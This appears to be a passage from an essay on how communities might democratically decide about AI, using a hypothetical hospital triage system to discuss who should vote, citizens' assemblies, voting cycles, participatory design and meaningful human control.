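Suppose the council holds a preliminary referendum on who may vote about the ranking system. It must still choose who may vote in that referendum. If it asks only the 80,000 residents, people across the boundary can complain that it has already shut them out, and a further vote on whether to include them would raise the same complaint. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) explains that a democracy needs a rule about who takes part before it can operate. Another democratic body could choose the rule, but then somebody must have chosen that body's members.

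Some philosophers conclude that any choice of group is largely arbitrary. One could then keep the existing groups, since new ones would be no less arbitrary, or let the people a boundary excludes challenge it at any time. Miller objects to both options. He says that people have sometimes improved democracy by redrawing boundaries, and that a group whose membership is always in dispute will struggle to make coherent decisions over time.

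Miller also thinks most writers focus too narrowly on the *constituency*, meaning who gets a vote. We must also settle the *domain*, meaning the place and people the decisions apply to, and the *scope*, meaning the issues on the agenda. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services, and that does not obviously make it undemocratic. If patients from outside the district object to the ranking system, the council could change the constituency by giving them votes. The government could instead narrow the council's scope by giving decisions about triage software to a regional body. Or the nurses could keep ranking the outsiders by hand, which would narrow the domain, though this would probably be hard to do in a single queue.

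### Giving a say to everyone affected

The best-known answer to the boundary problem is the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. Miller illustrates its appeal with parliaments that passed laws deeply affecting women before women could vote, and with a state that builds a nuclear power station close to its neighbour's border. In both cases, it seems a poor excuse that the decision-makers followed their own rules about who may vote.

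Goodin (2024) defends the principle in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* by asking why people vote together with their neighbours. He answers that neighbours are fairly certain to affect one another often, deeply and in many matters. Living nearby was only ever a rough sign that people would affect one another in these ways. Now that people also do so at a great distance, the old reasons for sharing a vote with neighbours are reasons for sharing one with distant people. Goodin's examples include wars and the dumping of farm surpluses, but his argument would also apply well to a company whose software sets the order of the queue in hundreds of faraway hospitals.

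Goodin proposes a higher tier of government with authority only over matters that cross boundaries, elected by everyone those matters affect. Local matters would stay local, so foreigners would not vote on a town's bus timetable, and no tier could intrude on private life. Each person would have one vote, because people's stakes should roughly even out over a wide enough agenda. Goodin admits that they may not even out for a body with a single purpose, such as a school board. They would be very uneven in a referendum on triage software, where a man with heart failure has far more at stake than a healthy student. One could weight votes by stakes, but people who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate.

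The principle also has a timing problem, because who is affected depends on what is decided. If the board rejects the ranking system, the company's other customers may notice nothing. But if the board accepts it and the company retrains the model on the district's records, rankings could change in every hospital that uses the model. So nobody can list the people affected before the vote. Including everyone whom any option might affect would avoid this problem, but could mean including nearly everyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critical article, concludes that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, and that on this reading the principle can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

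In *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, Gould gives the principle a smaller role. She thinks democracy starts with common activities. People who pursue shared goals in an institution, whether as citizens of a town or workers in a firm, should have equal rights to decide about it, since otherwise some of them would dominate others. Outsiders have a right to "democratic input" when a decision could seriously affect their ability to realise their basic human rights. Sometimes a hearing is enough, but people who would be more seriously affected than the decision-makers may need full voting rights. Decision-makers must ask outsiders what they want, not just imagine it.

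Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, reaches a more radical conclusion from coercion alone, without the all-affected principle. He argues that democrats must let everyone whom a state coerces take part in justifying that coercion. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so citizens may decide about them alone only if foreigners have had a part in giving them that right. Abizadeh takes the boundary problem to show that "the people" has no natural limits, and that a particular group's self-determination derives from that of humanity as a whole. A nation that claimed a right to decide about AI would then have to justify to the rest of the world why it should decide separately. Abizadeh considers five arguments for having borders and finds that only one, the need to protect minorities from domination, might let a group control its border alone. By analogy,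 a small Indigenous people would have a better claim to decide alone about AI than a large and secure nation.

### Counting outsiders' interests without giving them votes

In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz (2024) thinks the all-affected principle does little for self-determination and can damage it. She takes the principle to give everyone affected by a decision a right to participate in it, by voting or through some other direct influence. A weaker version that only required decision-makers to consider people's interests would not be distinctively democratic, because a benevolent monarch could satisfy it.

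In her first example, which comes from Robert Nozick, four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Giving her more votes than the suitors would not help, since they should have none. She should still be considerate to those she turns down.

Stilz argues that exempting personal choices from the principle would not be enough, because organisations have similar rights. In 2016 Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants, who outnumbered its students and faculty. If those applicants could vote on admissions, they would probably admit themselves, which would make it very hard for Harvard to carry out its educational purposes. Justice still limits what Harvard may do, so it may not reject people because of their race, religion or sex.

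Stilz asks why a political community can't have such a right if a university can. She imagines the Navajo Nation choosing between English-only and Navajo-language teaching in its elementary schools. Textbook sellers could lose profits and English teachers could lose jobs, but she believes the Navajo Nation alone should decide. She argues that after so many exceptions, the all-affected principle no longer settles who decides. That requires a separate account of which choices belong to which people and groups, and of the limits that justice sets.

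Stilz thinks communities must consider outsiders. She distinguishes a duty to take outsiders' justice-related interests into account, and balance them fairly against others, from a duty to give outsiders influence over the decision. Almost every moral theory accepts some duty to consider outsiders' interests. Defenders of the all-affected principle need to show that this duty requires giving outsiders influence, and one way is to argue that people protect their interests best by voting.

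To test this, Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose pollution blows into Bolivia. The two countries could hold a joint vote, but by her count there are 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians. If nearly all the Peruvians vote to keep the factories running for the jobs, the Bolivians lose, and the pollution continues with a democratic mandate. An international commission might protect the Bolivians better. It could hear representatives of both sides and let them appeal, without giving either population direct influence over the ruling. An international court could play a similar role. In *Defining the demos*, Saunders (2012) likewise prefers to restrict what a group may do to others, as the law does with individuals, rather than change who votes.

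None of this makes regulators better than voters in general. Stilz accepts that a shared vote can work well when people know and care about one another's interests, and that a cleverer voting rule might protect the Bolivians. Her commission also needs the power to make Peru obey. But she seems right that a small group of outsiders can gain very little from a vote in a large electorate. A hamlet downstream of a town can likewise gain very little from joining the town's vote on a data centre.

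Stilz thinks a group governs itself when its institutions reflect commitments that its members largely share, including commitments about how to handle disagreement. She would rather let her colleagues outvote her on whom to hire than have the dean impose the candidate Stilz prefers. But a vote can't create shared commitments. If the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany after 1945, with Americans outvoting Germans in a joint referendum, the Germans would not have been governing themselves. If residents regard the hospital's district as an administrative convenience, and the national health service as the thing they have built together, Stilz's argument favours a national decision about the ranking system.

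Her examples also begin with decision-makers whose rights few people dispute, such as a woman choosing her husband. It is much less clear whether a district may choose how its emergency department ranks an injured lorry driver who was passing through, and the comparison with marriage does not settle that question.

Stilz leaves open one argument for wider inclusion, which is that denying people a vote can mark them as inferior even if someone else fully protects their interests. She thinks this explains why justice often requires equal votes within a country, but she does not decide whether it applies between countries. If a few rich countries set the rules for AI systems used everywhere, people elsewhere could reasonably resent having only a right to complain to a court. Stilz also does not rule out that a reasonably just global democracy might one day become feasible.

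In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) doubts that any single principle can determine who should make a decision. A donor chooses where her money goes because it is hers, while a lecturer sets the exam because that tends to produce good exams. Valentini thinks that people's interests more often bear on *how* to decide than on *who* should decide. A hiring committee should treat candidates fairly, but it should not choose someone because he badly needs the job. This seems sensible, but it would be of limited help to a council deciding whether to extend the vote.

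### The hospital's model and two other districts

Suppose the company trained the ranking system on the records of patients from two other districts. Most of these patients will never come to the hospital. Do they get a say in whether the hospital uses the system?

Under the all-affected principle, whether the people whose records trained the model should have a say depends on how the hospital's decision would affect them. The company has already trained the model, so a refusal would not remove their records from it. But using the model could still affect them. If someone can extract traces of their records from it, each new installation creates another opportunity to do so. And if the northern and coastal hospitals use the same model, retraining it on the district's patients could change how it ranks patients at those hospitals.

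If these effects are real and regular, Goodin's approach would give the northern and coastal patients a vote at a higher tier, on rules for patient records and for retraining shared models, but not on where the district puts its screens. Gould would ask how serious the effects are. A changed ranking that delays treatment for a heart attack clearly bears on a basic human right, a leaked psychiatric history might, and a lost share of the company's profits doesn't. Abizadeh's argument gives these patients no say in the purchase, because the hospital isn't coercing them, although his argument might apply to a government that forced them to hand over their records.

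On Stilz's view, if the decision belongs to the district at all, the outside patients get no vote on the purchase. They still have claims that limit what the district may choose. If the company obtained the records wrongfully, or the system exposes them, even a large majority in the district would not make the purchase acceptable. A data protection authority or a court should be able to stop the purchase, and the patients should be able to bring the complaint themselves.

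A joint vote could go wrong in either direction. If each of the other districts has 100,000 people, they could impose a ranking system on 80,000 residents whose emergency department they never use. But the hospital's residents could outvote the other districts on the medical privacy of those districts' own patients if each has only 20,000 people. Goodin and Stilz disagree about who should decide because Goodin starts from who is affected, while Stilz starts from whose undertaking the hospital is. They would probably disagree less about the earlier decision to release the records. The northern and coastal patients had the most at stake in that decision, and it concerned their own hospitals, so both approaches support giving them a say in it.

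### Members who disagree

A community can also wrong its own members. Will Kymlicka, a liberal philosopher who defends special rights for minority cultures, argues in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998) that individual rights do not protect these cultures well enough. A state can respect every member's civil rights and still disempower a national minority by moving settlers into its territory, redrawing the boundaries of its local government or imposing another language.

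Kymlicka therefore defends *external protections*, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society. He is much more suspicious of *internal restrictions*, by which a group limits the freedom of its own members. Halley's *Culture Constrains* summarises his reasoning that groups that guard against outsiders usually just want to survive, and need not threaten their members' autonomy. Halley herself thinks cultural rights have much more fundamental problems.

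When Mayan-language activists in Chiapas ask for control over whether companies train models on their languages, they are asking for an external protection. If their communities forbade a woman from using an AI translator to write to a government office, that would be an internal restriction. A single rule can be both, since a community that bars AI companies from using its language also stops a poet from licensing her own poems to one of them. So a rule that is justified as a protection against outsiders may still need a separate justification to members.

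The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin worried about minorities within minorities, especially women. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), she argues that defenders of group rights pay too little attention to differences of power inside groups. Many of the practices that leaders defend as culture concern marriage, divorce, children and inheritance, so they affect women and girls most. Much of the pressure on them is also informal and takes place at home. A group with no formal discriminatory rules could therefore pass Kymlicka's test even if its daughters had far less freedom than its sons.

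A village council might ban chatbots out of a sincere wish to protect its traditions, and the people who lose most could be young women who were using them to ask about contraception or divorce law. In *Susan Okin Responds*, a reply to her critics, Okin recommends independent discussions with the women of any culture whose spokesmen claim group rights. She thinks the young women matter most, because older women may owe their standing to the existing rules. She also notes that young women disagree among themselves, as the French debate over headscarves showed, so some may support the chatbot ban.

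The proposal is good, but someone has to hold those discussions, and a state that has mistreated the group may be a poor choice. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have overlooked how the state helps make members vulnerable to their group, and that considering this reveals options that suit women and girls better than the ones scholars usually debate. A private clinic or a lawyer who speaks their language might help the young women in the village more than a government order to legalise chatbots.

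### May a community forbid private use?

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that in an ideal world we would not need to limit who may vote, but we should limit what they may vote about. Stilz argues that a democracy's decisions bind people only if it respects freedom of conscience, personal privacy and the choice of an occupation. Neither is writing about AI, but their reasoning supports a strong presumption against banning private use. A resident who asks a chatbot about her religious doubts is doing something very close to reading or thinking, and her neighbours can't justify a ban just by saying that the answers she gets may eventually change the character of the town.

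The presumption is weaker when private use takes something from other people. A nurse who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot at home discloses the patient's secrets. A man who uploads recordings of a ceremony that his community keeps confidential gives away something that doesn't belong to him alone. In such cases the community can forbid the act without forbidding the tool. It should also have to say who is wronged, not just affected, because almost any private habit affects someone.

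Voluntary associations can ask more of their members than towns can ask of their residents, because members can leave more easily. A poetry circle may require its members to write without AI even at home, and a member who hates the rule can join another circle. A town can't reasonably expect someone to move away over such a rule if their job, house and ageing parents are all there.

### Is freedom to leave enough?

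Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist who would keep the state out of most groups' internal affairs, has treated the freedom to leave a community as central. As Okin describes his earlier work, he judges a way of life by whether its members are prepared to acquiesce in it, rather than whether they chose it freely. On this view, a liberal society should leave even illiberal groups alone, as long as it protects members who appeal to it for help. One argument for this approach is that it spares the state from judging every custom. Another is that a community that drives people away may have to reconsider its rules.

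Okin objects that acquiescence proves little if members have no power or have learned from childhood to expect less. Kukathas thinks a court should annul a forced marriage when the bride asks, but her family can make it very hard for her to ask. Okin also describes Ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel where boys learn almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic. A boy from such a school may leave as an adult, but he is badly prepared for any life except religious study. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, Okin (2002) therefore calls for a *realistic* right of exit rather than a merely formal one. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) also says the right depends on circumstances, including the character of the group, the surrounding society and the status of the person who wants to leave.

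Property can matter as much as schooling. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by expelled Hutterites for a share of their colony's communal assets. Members who know they would leave with nothing have a strong reason to keep quiet.

AI could make it harder to leave a community, whether the community refuses AI or adopts it. If employers outside expect people to work with AI, a young person from a community that forbids it starts at a disadvantage. A community that wants to keep AI out of its common life could reduce this harm by letting its schools teach how the technology works. On the other hand, if every hospital, school and employer within reach has adopted AI, people who object to it have nowhere to go. Leaving is also harder when a community's AI depends on data from its members. If a village has trained a language model on recordings of a woman's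 voice, she can't simply take them with her when she moves away, so the village should have agreed with her beforehand what would happen to them.

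## How can a community reach a decision about AI?

If everyone accepts that the hospital's district should decide about the ranking system, residents could hold a referendum, leave the decision to the elected council, convene a citizens' assembly or debate the system online.

| Procedure | Who sets the options? | Who learns about them? | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Usually the council, sometimes residents who collect signatures | Any voter who makes the effort | Only if a law or an earlier promise makes it binding |
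| Elected body | Its members and officials, often starting from a company's offer | Members who read the papers and attend hearings | Usually, if the body has power over the matter |
| Citizens' assembly | Organisers set the question, and members often draft the proposals | A few dozen people, over several days | Rarely |
| Online deliberation | Organisers set the question, and participants may add proposals | Anyone who joins, very unevenly | Rarely |

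A referendum includes the most people, but the question on the ballot has to be short. Voters asked "Should the hospital use AI to rank patients?" wouldn't know from the question whether the system may also call patients and assign beds. A council can amend the AI company's offer clause by clause, though its members may hear more from the company than from patients.

Elected politicians can also be well informed without having the power to decide. A committee of the Irish parliament held hearings on AI in five different months and made 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to RTÉ, the national broadcaster. One was for the government to convene a citizens' assembly on AI. The committee had to repeat that request in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

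Online deliberation is cheap and can involve thousands of people, but people with time and strong opinions are the most likely to join. The organiser also decides what to do with the answers. In Collective Constitutional AI, one of the projects that *Position* reviews, the AI company Anthropic used public input to write principles for a chatbot but kept control of the chatbot itself.

### Two assemblies on AI

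A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who study an issue and recommend policies. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers then drew the 40 members in a weighted lottery, which gave some volunteers better odds so that the group would match the population more closely.

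The weighting partly corrected the under-representation of people who placed themselves on the political right. They made up 11.2 per cent of survey respondents, 6.8 per cent of volunteers and 8.1 per cent of the assembly. But no lottery can include the nine in ten people who never answered the letter. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about AI, and a hospital would particularly want to hear from them.

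After hearing from experts, the members narrowed eight groups of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and an independent body to audit AI. They also wanted everyone to keep the choice of whether to use AI, and limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. They summarized their view as "AI, good servant, bad master." This principle is clear, but it is too general to settle specific cases, such as whether a hospital may let software assign beds overnight.

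The choice of experts could have influenced the results. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, gave the opening lecture and spoke again the next day. The members later proposed lasting funding for AI research at EPFL and other universities, and for Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to build. Their average view of AI also became more favourable. This doesn't prove that anyone steered them. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and people in the earlier survey already trusted universities far more than technology companies. Even so, a district deciding whether to buy a product should invite some experts who have nothing to gain from the decision.

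The organisers offer the assembly's non-binding proposals as a basis for academic and political discussion. Salathé hopes to extend the process to the whole country, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.

An Irish citizens' jury on AI in health care came closer to making a decision. IPPOSI, a platform for patient organisations, science and industry, ran the jury from September to December 2024 (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). An independent lottery selected 24 jurors from 371 detailed applications, using census data to balance the group. The jurors heard experts in six online sessions and met in person for a weekend. They voted on each recommendation by choosing "love it", "like it", "live with it", "lament it" or "loathe it". A recommendation passed if at least 80 per cent chose one of the first three. The jury made 25 recommendations,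 including a statutory regulator for AI in health care, a national strategy and human oversight.

### When every option loses

A vote can go wrong even if everyone is well informed. Suppose the district has narrowed its choice to no AI, advisory-only use and autonomous operation, in which the system calls patients and assigns beds itself. Residents fall into three groups of equal size:

- **Group 1, the sceptics,** rank no AI first, advisory-only second and autonomous last.
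- **Group 2, the moderates,** rank advisory-only first, autonomous second and no AI last. They think the hospital needs help but would like nurses to stay in charge of the queue.
- **Group 3, the all-or-nothing voters,** rank autonomous first, no AI second and advisory-only last. They think a system that only gives advice adds a screen for nurses to check and saves them no work.

The council now compares the options in pairs. Using no AI beats advisory-only AI by two to one, because the sceptics and the all-or-nothing voters prefer it. Advisory-only AI beats autonomous AI by two to one, with support from the sceptics and the moderates. But autonomous AI also beats using no AI by two to one, because the moderates and the all-or-nothing voters prefer it. For every option the council could adopt, there is another that two-thirds of residents prefer. Condorcet, whose jury theorem came up earlier,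 described such voting cycles in the eighteenth century.

Councils often handle three options by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the third. Here, that lets whoever sets the order of votes choose the result:

| First vote | Option held back for the final vote | Result if people vote honestly | Result if people vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI or advisory-only | Autonomous | Autonomous | Advisory-only |
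| Advisory-only or autonomous | No AI | No AI | Autonomous |
| Autonomous or no AI | Advisory-only | Advisory-only | No AI |

When people vote honestly, the option held back always wins, but some residents might anticipate this. If the council holds back autonomous operation, the sceptics can work out that "no AI" will win the first vote and lose the final one, leaving them with the option they like least. They do better to choose advisory-only in the first vote. The last column shows the results when all three groups think ahead like this. The order still determines the outcome, so a council leader who expects strategic voting only has to choose a different order.

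Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Each option is one group's first choice, another's second and another's last, so any rule that treats all voters and all options equally must produce a tie. The Irish jury's 80 per cent rule wouldn't help either. If each group can live with its top two options, every option has the support of two-thirds of residents, so none passes. The hospital would then keep its existing practice by default. Nurses would carry on ranking patients themselves, or the AI system would keep running if the hospital had already installed it.

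The cycle disappears when everyone's preferences fit one scale, running from no AI through advisory-only AI to autonomous AI. A voter's favourite can be anywhere on the scale, but the voter must like other options less the further they are from that favourite in either direction. The sceptics and the moderates already fit this pattern, but the all-or-nothing voters don't, because they prefer both ends of the scale to the middle.

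Suppose the hospital improves the advisory-only option so that the system also fills in forms for the nurses. The all-or-nothing voters now rank autonomous first, advisory-only second and no AI last. Advisory-only then beats no AI with their votes and the moderates', and beats autonomous with the votes of the moderates and the sceptics, so it wins whatever order the options are voted on.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters are ordered by their favourite option on one scale, the middle voter's favourite can't lose to any other option, however many there are. The middle voter and everyone who wants at least as much AI form a majority against any option with less AI, and the middle voter and everyone who wants no more than that form a majority against any option with more.

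Discussion might bring people's preferences onto one scale even if nobody changes their favourite. There is some evidence that discussion brings people closer, though it doesn't test this exact point. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on public space in Montréal, includes a street design study in which 28 residents rated and ranked images of streets, partly in small groups. Structured discussion increased agreement on some criteria but didn't eliminate disagreement. Across the thesis's studies, people agreed more about some visible features of a street than about whether it was inclusive. The district's residents might likewise find it easier to agree on whether a screen is readable than on whether a queue is fair.

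Real decisions about AI also involve more than one scale. Residents may disagree about how much the system should do, what records the company may keep and how much the hospital should pay. When they vote on packages that combine these issues, cycles can return even if everyone's views on each issue are orderly.

### Collective decisions while building a system

The vote above concerns the ranking system as a finished product. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that communities could make collective decisions throughout such a system's development. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

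In their scheme, people first decide together whether to authorise an AI system. If they do, they can then decide what training data to use, how to label it, what type of model to build, what developers should train the model to achieve and which values it should follow. Later they decide whether the finished system is good enough to launch, and what information and principles should guide it once it is running.

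Authorisation can be a simple yes or no, but Bachmann and colleagues focus on a conditional yes. Residents might accept the ranking system only if it rarely misses a heart attack and works as well for seasonal farm workers as for other patients. The community would set such conditions before development begins. It might have to vote again once development ends, because people can disagree about whether the system has met the conditions.

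Choosing which measures to use resembles electing a committee, since a few must be picked from a long list, and some voting rules for this give minorities fair representation. To set the required score on each measure, Bachmann and colleagues suggest methods based on the median, the middle value. Suppose five representatives propose that the system may rank at most 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of heart attacks too low. The average is 4.2 per cent and the median is 3. If the most permissive representative exaggerates and proposes 50 per cent, the average rises to 12.2 but the median is still 3. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing the measures and the scores together.

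They also describe the running system as a function:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

At the hospital, X would be the information about waiting patients, each P would be what one person or group wants from the system, and Y would be the ranking. This makes it possible to test whether the system responds to people's wishes. For example, if every group prefers one ranking to another, the system shouldn't produce the one they all like less. A group also shouldn't get a ranking it likes less because it stated its wishes. Equal treatment is not enough, because a system could treat all groups equally by ignoring them all.

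AI systems are too complex to guarantee such properties, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often a system violates them. One test is to run a system with and without the groups' wishes. If the groups prefer the result produced without their wishes, the system fails the test.

The model doesn't specify who should have a say or how much weight each group should get. Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide the weights democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. But somebody has to choose that council, which raises the boundary problem again. Residents also have to judge for themselves how many missed heart attacks are acceptable, because the model only combines their answers.

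The scheme also doesn't give anyone the power to enforce a decision. Bachmann and colleagues do not count the company as a stakeholder, because it ultimately decides what the function looks like. The company could fail every test and still refuse to change the system. Their model also leaves out monitoring after launch. When a hospital buys a finished product, many of the decisions in the scheme have already been made. The district can't vote on training data that the company collected years ago, but it can still refuse authorisation, set conditions for launch and perhaps change some settings.

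### The Right to AI

*Position* starts from how much power people have rather than from voting rules. Its "Right to AI" adapts the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape their city rather than leave it to planners and markets. It measures people's power using Arnstein's ladder, which has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to educate or "cure" participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein regarded as tokenism because people may speak but can't make anyone act. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

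If the hospital sends out a leaflet about the ranking system, it is informing residents. Giving one resident a seat on a board of twelve is probably placation, unless that resident can block the purchase.

*Position* turns the ladder into four tiers for AI:

- **Consumer-based:** people use AI products and at most fill in a survey.
- **Private organisation-led:** companies take some feedback from users but keep control.
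- **Government-controlled:** public agencies set rules and may consult the public.
- **Citizen-controlled:** communities have real authority, for example through citizens' assemblies that oversee the use of AI or trusts that manage local data.

Even in the citizen-controlled tier, specialists would make many technical decisions in fields such as medicine, while communities set the goals. The tiers are less clear than the ladder because they combine how much power people have with which institution is in charge. A government can listen to people less than a company does. The hospital's elected council is also a government body, but it is the main way residents exercise control in the district.

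*Position* then reviews nine participatory projects. In one, WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for distributing donated food. In tests on past data, the algorithm allocated more food to organisations in poorer areas than human decision-makers had. Another project produced translation datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, but outsiders later turned some of this work into commercial assets. A Māori initiative kept control over how others could use the community's language data. The projects did better when local people joined early and stayed involved, and when organisers were open about goals and unequal resources.

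The nine cases give good reason to think that participation can improve a design, though *Position* doesn't compare them with similar projects that lacked participation. They are weaker evidence that participation transfers power, and *Position* acknowledges that many of the projects shared knowledge rather than power. The main results it lists include datasets, prototypes and less biased diagnoses, but no system that participants refused or shut down.

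*The urban right to AI*, a thesis by *Position*'s lead author, Rashid Mushkani, develops the idea. It treats AI systems, like streets, as things a city must commission, evaluate and periodically re-commission. Its rules for public contracts include audits, controls on updates and sunset clauses, which end permission on a set date. Combined with the shutdown power in Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism, described earlier, these rules let a community change a system or take it out of service, as well as have a say in its design.

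A sunset clause also changes what happens when residents can't agree. An open-ended contract keeps the ranking system until a majority removes it, while a sunset clause ends it unless a majority renews it. If the company wrote the contract, it probably chose open-ended terms to keep the system running.

### Does participation just lend approval?

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part without giving them any real power. Even accurate figures can be used for this. In a workshop that Mushkani describes, residents compared an image model tuned to community preferences with the original. They preferred the tuned model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. A company could truthfully advertise that residents chose its model in 70 per cent of the judgements where they had a preference, although they chose it in only a third of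 all judgements. Mushkani argues that cities should treat the neutral answers as useful information.

The Irish jury is a better test of the charge because it reported a year before the government published its strategy for AI in health care. In April 2025, the health minister promised in a written reply to parliament that the jury's recommendations would "help inform" this strategy (Oireachtas, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But the minister also said the strategy would promote the use of AI, so the government had apparently already decided to use it. That decision did not overrule the jury, which had itself asked for a national strategy.

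The finished strategy appeared in March 2026. "Human in the loop" is one of its six principles, according to the Irish health service's announcement, *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare* (HSE, 2026). A year earlier, an interview in Medical Independent (2025) had linked this principle to the jury's recommendation of "human-monitored AI". In *Strategy meets reality*, Ward (2026), who is a partner at the consultancy EY and not an independent evaluator, goes further and describes the strategy as grounded in the jury's recommendations.

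The government may have wanted human oversight anyway. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and the minister mentioned it together with compliance with the Act in the Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*. A recommendation that the government adopted against its own inclination would be better evidence of the jury's influence. The jury's request for a regulator, which led the coverage in Ryan's (2025) *Calls for a regulator to oversee AI use in healthcare*, might have tested this. In the April reply, the minister mentioned guidance from the existing health watchdog but no new regulator for AI in health care.

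The jury wasn't obviously a sham, but there is little evidence that it changed the government's plans. It also couldn't represent the people who would work with the systems. The Irish Times' *Health unions say HSE has ‘ploughed ahead’ with AI strategy* (2026) reports that unions complained the health service had "ploughed ahead" without consulting workers properly. Approval from 24 members of the public doesn't replace consulting nurses, whom a works council or union might represent.

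One remedy is to make assemblies independent of the people whose plans they judge. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence makes it harder for organisers to steer the members, but nobody has to obey an assembly that no government has empowered. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* instead recommends that the British government establish a standing assembly on AI and society. Unlike a jury that disbands after its report, it could ask ministers a year later what they had done with its advice, but it would depend on the government for its survival.

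The hospital's board could avoid much of the problem by bringing residents together before it signs a contract and letting them recommend rejecting the AI as well as improving it. The board should also say in advance what it will do if they recommend rejection. If it won't say, residents have good reason to suspect that it has already decided.

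## When is human control over AI effective?

Communities that accept AI often require that a human stay in control, and the hospital's district would probably ask for the same. Some American emergency departments already work this way. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes software that uses a patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and means of arrival to predict how likely the patient is to need intensive care, emergency surgery or admission. Within seconds it recommends an urgency level from 1 to 5 with a short explanation, and the nurse can choose a different level. This gives her formal control, but how much she has in practice depends on what she knows, how much time she has and what happens when she disagrees.

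### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, an agoraphobic may see a good reason to go outside and help someone in the street, but his phobia stops him from acting on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to people acting through machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human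 control.

The first is *tracking*. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. In one example, software was trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but most of the wolves stood in snow and the software had learned to look for snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

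The hospital's system could make the same kind of mistake. Patients who come by ambulance are usually sicker than those who walk in, so the system might learn to rely heavily on how people arrive. It would then rank most patients correctly but put a farmer with a heart attack near the bottom because his son drove him in. The hospital could look for such mistakes by changing one fact at a time in old records and seeing whether the ranking changes when it should.

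The ranking must also respond to what people want from it. If the district decides that a child in severe pain should go ahead of an adult at the same medical risk, the order should change. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system can respond to the reasons closest to each action and still neglect broader ones. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian without following the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the ranking could use every blood pressure reading and still leave some patients waiting longer than the four-hour maximum the hospital promised.

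Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons an AI system should respond to. They think a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, rather than its driver's private interpretation of them. They also accept that people can have meaningful control over a system and use it for a bad purpose, as when a commander knowingly orders an unlawful attack. So the theory can't replace a community's decision about AI, because somebody still has to decide which reasons the ranking should respond to. The earlier arguments for self-determination are about who should make that decision.

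The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be present when something goes wrong. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they chose to drink.

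An organisation can easily split these two kinds of understanding between different people. The company's engineers might know that scores are unreliable for patients with few past records, but assume that nurses will correct them. The nurses might know that they are responsible for the queue, but not that some scores are unreliable. Nobody would then meet the tracing condition, even though everyone had acted in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. They propose closing it partly through training and partly by requiring designers to let users check a system before relying on it.

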